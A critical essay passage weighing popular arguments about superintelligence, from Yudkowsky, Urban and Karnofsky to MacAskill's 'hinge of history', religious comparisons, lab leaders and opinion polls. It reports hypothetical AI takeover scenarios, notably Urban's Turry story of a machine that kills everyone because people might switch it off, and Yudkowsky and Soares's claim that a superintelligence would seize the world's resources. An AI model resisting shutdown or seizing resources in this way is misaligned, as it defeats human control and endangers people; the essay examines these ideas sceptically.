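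The last two premises describe the world of 2007 and can go out of date. The first people to study a neglected problem can work on its easiest parts, so their effort counts for more. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* adds that when the stakes are high enough, preparation should start as soon as possible because time may be short. Thorstad's reply, that early safety methods may not fit later machines, still applies. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill attended seminars on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought they would have little impact. He later said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had been wrong and that the work had been enormously influential. His account is some evidence that early work can change a debate, but it doesn't show that the work made any machine safer.

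Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a longer version of the case in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events this century, and that whatever replaces them could fill the galaxy with stable civilisations for billions of years. This century would then be our last chance to influence the change. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These figures rely mainly on Cotra's biological anchors, so the doubts about her method also apply to them.

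### What the writers promise and threaten

Two other popular works made the case more vividly. Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) opens by claiming that the most important thing we can ever do is handle the arrival of smarter-than-human machines wisely. Tim Urban wrote two long illustrated essays on AI in 2015 for his blog, Wait But Why. The table compares what the five sources offer an ordinary reader.

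| Source | Hope | Fear | Answer to disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Food for the hungry, cures for the sick, smarter people | Instant extinction | Intelligence is more than book learning |
| Anissimov and Mijic | Western living standards or better for everyone, with clean power | Conflict, if wisdom lags behind wealth | None; success is the starting assumption |
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | No pain, ageing, death or poverty | Everyone dead | Evolution left us with biases that mislead us about AI |
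| Wait But Why | An end to hunger, disease and ageing | Extinction caused by a machine with a trivial goal | Urban once doubted it too |
| Cold Takes | Explosive growth and digital people | Hostile AI, or one group's values fixed for billions of years | Every other view is just as strange |

Muehlhauser promises the most. In the chapter *Engineering Utopia*, he argues that pain evolved only to signal injury, and that a different system could do the same without hurting. He adds that people who uploaded their minds could keep backup copies. Machines that assemble goods atom by atom would make a block of diamond as easy to produce as a block of coal, and nobody would go hungry or homeless. Urban imagines a 60-year-old walking into an "age refresher" and coming out with the body of a 30-year-old.

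Both writers often reason that something will be achievable because no law of physics forbids it, but physics also allows a bridge across the Atlantic, and that doesn't make one practical. Their case also depends heavily on atom-by-atom manufacturing, which Kurzweil expected by the 2020s, according to Urban, but no machine of that kind exists in 2026. A superintelligence might invent one, but that argument assumes the power of superintelligence, which a doubtful reader wants explained.

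Urban also contradicts himself. He writes that no one can know what a superintelligence will do, and that anyone who claims otherwise hasn't understood the idea. A few pages later he expects it to solve climate change, cancer and world hunger, and to find the answers to the hardest ethical questions obvious.

The threats are just as large. Urban tells the story of Turry, a machine whose only goal is to write notes in neat handwriting. Its makers connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, tiny robots all over the Earth release a poison gas, because people might switch Turry off and their atoms are useful. Muehlhauser, in the chapter *Not Built to Think About AI*, suggests an engineered virus or existing nuclear weapons, and says he isn't predicting either. Both writers want readers to see that a machine wouldn't need to hate people to be able to kill them all.

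These texts devote much less space to employment than to immortality and extinction. Anissimov expected AI to create enormous wealth and run the power plants, but didn't discuss how people would then earn a living. A reader in 2009 or 2013 was far more likely to lose a job than to have their mind uploaded, so this was a strange omission.

### How they answer disbelief

Urban gives three reasons why people ignore the subject. Films have made it look silly, most of us don't believe in a change until we see it, and our minds return to everyday things whatever is going on around us. He says he was a doubter before he started reading, which makes the essays friendlier than most writing of this kind.

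Muehlhauser draws on a 1978 psychology study in which people judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed sixteen times as many. Accidents are more vivid, so they come to mind more easily. Muehlhauser argues that when we think about superhuman AI, all the examples that come to mind are fictional, and in fiction the heroes usually win.

The same bias that might make someone too sceptical can also make someone too worried. Turry's story is fictional but vivid, and each added detail makes it more convincing, even though it also makes events less likely to go exactly that way. Urban's example of an overblown scare story is the "grey goo" scenario, in which a robot that copies itself every 100 seconds would need about 130 doublings, or around three and a half hours, to consume all life on Earth. After the essay came out, Eric Drexler, who had coined the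 term, wrote to Urban that the story "belongs with the zombies".

Karnofsky admits that the oddness of living at such a special time was probably the main reason he rejected these arguments for years. He responds by considering the alternatives. If our descendants take 500 years, or even 100,000, to settle the galaxy, that delay would be smaller than one pixel on a chart of the galaxy's whole history, so we would still be living at the very start. Someone who thinks it will never happen needs to explain why nobody will do it in all the time available. He also points out that recent economic growth can't last another 10,000 years, because growth of 2% a year would multiply output by about 10⁸⁶, vastly more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

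This argument is a good reply to anyone who regards the present as normal, but it gives less support to the claim about this century. A delay of 100,000 years may not be visible on Karnofsky's chart, but it would remove nearly every reason for a person alive today to act, and he accepts that the slower view is less urgent.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that smarter-than-human machines are possible. If they are possible, the reader gives a 70% chance that they arrive within the century. If they arrive, the reader gives a 60% chance that they transform the world. The chance of all three is then

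0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, or about 38%.

As these illustrative numbers show, a reader can find each step more likely than not and still think the whole claim is probably false. Facing the Intelligence Explosion notes that we tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Muehlhauser uses this point against people who expect everything to turn out well, but his own case also requires several things to be true. Besides human-level AI and an intelligence explosion after it, Muehlhauser and Salamon have to show that the outcome could be either disastrous or wonderful.

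Sceptics can also misuse multiplication. Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have come true, so someone who gives transformation a low chance because the machines will probably never arrive has counted the same doubt twice. Splitting an argument into many small steps also makes it look weak, since ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. A project that fails at one step can often reach the same end by another route, which the multiplication leaves out.

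Whether to pay attention now depends on what attention can achieve, so we can't answer that question just by multiplying in a fourth probability.

### Low odds and tiny odds

Advocates think their case holds at probabilities far below 38%. A more doubtful reader might put the chance that such machines are possible at 50%, the chance that they then arrive within the century at 30%, and the chance that they then transform the world at 30%, which gives a joint probability of 4.5%. If one such transformation in twenty would end in human extinction, the chance of extinction by this route is about 1 in 440. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 18 million deaths. Governments pay astronomers to look for large asteroids, although the chance that one strikes in the next hundred years is much smaller than 1 in 440, and people insure their houses against fires that will probably never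 happen.

This reasoning seems sound. It justifies some attention and spending without relying on claims about future generations or other galaxies. It doesn't justify any particular amount, because that depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

Expected-value reasoning becomes unreliable when the number of lives at stake is so large that the probability hardly matters. If a trillion trillion people might live in the future, then a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one part in a million trillion would save a million lives on average, more than almost any hospital. But nobody can estimate a probability that small or distinguish it from an equally small chance that the project makes things worse, so the expected benefit might be zero or negative.

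Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal reward makes belief in God the better bet. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a modern version called "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your money and threatens, without any evidence, to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. If the number is large enough, a person who simply multiplies it by the probability of the threat being real will pay. A useful check on such arguments is to divide the probability by a billion. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on the evidence. Karnofsky's case passes this test when he argues from a more than 10% chance that AI will transform the world by 2036, since those odds would concern people alive now. His case is closer to Pascal's wager when most of the value at stake comes from the next few billion years.

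In 2010, a few months after the GOOD series ended, such reasoning led Roko Mijic to suggest on the forum LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped create it. The idea caused uproar and anxiety among some readers. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes how the idea draws on older religious arguments and treats expecting such a being as a form of implicit religion.

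### "The rapture of the nerds"

Critics made the comparison with religion long before that paper. Urban quotes the best-known jibe about the Singularity, "the rapture of the nerds". *The "Rapture" and the "Singularity" Have Much in Common*, published in the religious magazine First Things, argues that both events happen at a specific moment, rest on faith and offer hope that death will be defeated.

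*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), by a scholar of religion, compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both traditions present the coming change as inevitable. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil, and the saved will live for ever in a new kingdom with perfected bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil describe minds that suffer in bodies that forget and die. They expect evolution, working through technology, to free these minds soon and let them live for ever in machines. Both writers also expect computers to recreate the dead.

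Geraci argues that such books influence how the public and governments see AI, so their religious content should be open to debate, though he doesn't claim that it makes their predictions false. He also shows that other attitudes are possible. In Japan, Shinto priests took part in ceremonies to introduce some of the first factory robots, and people there found it easier to think of a robot as a partner than as a saviour.

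The resemblance of these predictions to prophecy is a reason to check them for particular mistakes, such as confidence in dates, belief that the outcome is inevitable, and hope of personal rescue, but it doesn't show whether a machine will outperform scientists. Kurzweil can be accused of all three mistakes. Yudkowsky is less open to the accusation because he thinks the outcome depends on what people do and fears that it will be fatal, though prophecies of doom can attract believers too.

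In the 2016 survey, researchers trained in North America gave much later dates for superhuman AI than researchers from Asia. We might expect the North American group to give the earliest dates if Christian ideas about the end of the world explained most of the belief in early superhuman AI. This is only indirect evidence, since a researcher can expect capable machines without expecting salvation, but it suggests that something besides religious background produces the forecasts.

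Muehlhauser grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith, and within a few years was running the Singularity Institute. In Facing the Intelligence Explosion, he imagines a critic saying that he simply replaced one cosmic mission with another. He doesn't think this is quite what happened, but he grants that parts of it are true and that his psychology is some evidence about how far to trust him. He asks readers to be very skeptical of what he writes.

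### Do we live at the most important time?

People in other periods have also believed that everything depended on them. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to unify the country because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The example comes from MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which gives the most developed argument against thinking that we live at the decisive moment. He had first posted a version in 2019 as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*

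MacAskill defines how influential a person is at a given time by how much good that person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly, instead of investing it. He then tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live. His first argument has three steps:

1. Before looking at the evidence, treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the million most influential is then a million divided by the total.
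2. If there will be a hundred trillion people, that chance is one in a hundred million. If there will be a trillion trillion, it is one in a million trillion.
3. To get from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence must favour the claim by about ten million to one. A good medical trial with a just significant result favours its conclusion by about three to one, and the case for a decisive century consists of informal arguments.

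He also calls the claim "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards comes out in perfect order, it probably wasn't shuffled. Similarly, if we seem to be the most important people in history, we have probably made a mistake, because people notice their own times more easily than other periods and like to believe that their causes matter.

MacAskill's second argument is historical. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass money on to us, because they believed in witches and knew nothing of asteroid risks. He expects our successors to be wiser than us in the same way. Money invested at a 5% return also grows about 17,000-fold over 200 years.

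Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replied that the definition of influence is ambiguous and criticised both arguments. One weakness is that we aren't random members of a long human future, because we know we live near its beginning. About a hundred billion people have been born so far. If the million most influential people are all among the first trillion, a random member of that trillion has a one in a million chance of being one of them, a trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. The evidence would still have to favour the claim by about 100,000 to one, so MacAskill's argument survives in a weaker form.

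The public claim is also about a century, and most people who live through an important century have little influence on it. If one of the next ten centuries will be decisive, each has a one in ten chance before we consider any evidence, and ordinary evidence can raise that considerably. MacAskill considers a similar limited version and still finds it unlikely that we are better placed to influence the future than everyone in the next thousand years. Investing for future generations works only if someone is there to inherit the money and can still change things. Extinction would prevent that, and so might a machine that permanently imposed its values on the world.

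MacAskill has since changed his mind considerably. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing people who extend broad historical trends with people who study how a particular process works, and thought the second group had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next decade is special because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views, and wished he had tracked his comparison more formally. His change of mind is some evidence for the claim, because he had argued the opposite in print. His informal comparison is weaker evidence, because it is easy to remember the bold predictions that came true.

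### Present harms, profit and the choice of remedy

Muehlhauser ended his chapter on utopia by asking readers to put "utopia tomorrow" above slight improvements to lives that are already rich. A reader who could pay for malaria nets might reasonably object that many lives are not rich. Researchers who study the harms of existing AI, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, have similarly complained that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from biased decisions, exploited workers and surveillance, and from the companies responsible.

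Experiments can partly test the complaint that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025. They showed participants different headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risk and others about present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is evidence against the complaint as a claim about public opinion, but it leaves open whether the warnings divert research grants and politicians' time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

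Some people also suspect the motives of those who make this case. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that vague basic concepts and researchers' worldviews have encouraged bold predictions about AI since the field's early days, and that some people exploit the turmoil around it. Company heads can attract investors by calling their product the most powerful technology in history, even when they also call it dangerous. Yudkowsky was not selling AI in 2007, but he ended his talk by asking for help with a problem that his own nonprofit worked on.

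A financial interest is a good reason not to take someone's word for a claim, but it doesn't justify rejecting evidence that others can check. It also can't explain why some people make the case. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Popular writers tend to spend little time on what should follow if a reader accepts that the subject matters. In 2007 Yudkowsky recommended research on how an AI could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, which was his own field. Karnofsky ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, advising people to do things that would help on many views and otherwise to prepare to act later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists several challenges besides hostile machines,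 including new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, and the treatment of digital minds, and each would need a different response.

MacAskill explained on the podcast why he expects trouble even if AI systems behave as intended. In his thought experiment, the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives in ten years, while people think no faster. About three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts little more than a day. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an international convention as a remedy. Once experts agreed that AI had crossed a defined threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together. Showing that a month is enough, or that other countries would come, would take an argument beyond the size of the stakes.

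### When the laboratories took up the message

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He warned readers not to assume it was far off. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he suggested that creativity might emerge from a few algorithms running on a great deal of computing power. His message was much the same as Yudkowsky's, but he had more confidence in simple methods.

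Ten years later, Altman ran a company with hundreds of millions of users, and his tone had changed. In "The Gentle Singularity", a blog post of June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful real-world work to follow in 2027. But he also expected that people in the 2030s would love their families, play games and swim in lakes, and that each wonder would soon seem routine. For Vinge, nothing past the event horizon could be foreseen, but Altman used the phrase for a change so gradual that people might live through it without much alarm.

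Yudkowsky, by contrast, became more pessimistic. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that engineers can't choose what modern AI systems will end up wanting, because they grow the systems by training instead of designing them part by part. A superintelligence with its own goals, they say, would use the world's resources for those goals, and humans would lose any fight over the resources. The 2007 talk presented both curing the sick and wiping out humanity as possible, depending on the AI. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on building one.

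Yudkowsky explained the danger to the journalist Ezra Klein by comparing people to ants whose nest is on a building site. The builders destroy the nest because they want a skyscraper, not because they hate ants. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport picked out passages from the interview that he considered sloppy or exaggerated. The comparison makes it easy to understand how indifference could be dangerous, but it can't show that we will build something with the power and independence of a construction company, which is what most critics doubt.

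Some people inside AI laboratories now write about the Singularity in the present tense. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asks how to come to terms with "living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026). He says AI has already changed his life for better and for worse. He thinks commercial and national rivalry is drowning out the larger question of what AI means for the human species, and that development will continue at breakneck speed unless there is a coordinated worldwide slowdown.

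In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The Indian news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei's 2024 essay had mostly described how AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty. A reader could fairly ask why people who want AI development to slow down are among those developing it. They usually answer that others would press ahead without them, which may be true, but every competitor can give the same answer.

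Yudkowsky's premise that almost nobody is paying attention no longer holds, now that bestsellers and company heads are making the case, so the premise about extra effort needs a new defence. Too few people may still be working on the hardest problems, but an advocate now has to name those problems.

### What the public thinks, and whether arguments change minds

Opinion polls are mostly about AI in general, and only a few mention machines smarter than humans. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned and 38% felt both equally. People could be more concerned because of deepfakes or customer-service chatbots, so the poll is weak evidence of belief in superintelligence.

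Job losses worry people more than the popular essays suggest. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 American adults, and 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But it is easy to call something a concern, and the pollsters didn't ask when respondents expected the job losses or how much they would give up to prevent them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults about "superhuman" AI in autumn 2025. About 64% said that nobody should develop it at all, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The question comes closest to the claim, but it comes from a campaigning group, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if they are not told of any drawback. Someone can also want a ban on superhuman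 AI while thinking that it will never exist.

Hoes and Gilardi found that reading a headline can raise concern, at least for the duration of a survey. Longer arguments between informed people have had less effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to assess threats to human survival. Over several months they exchanged written arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates had barely moved closer together.
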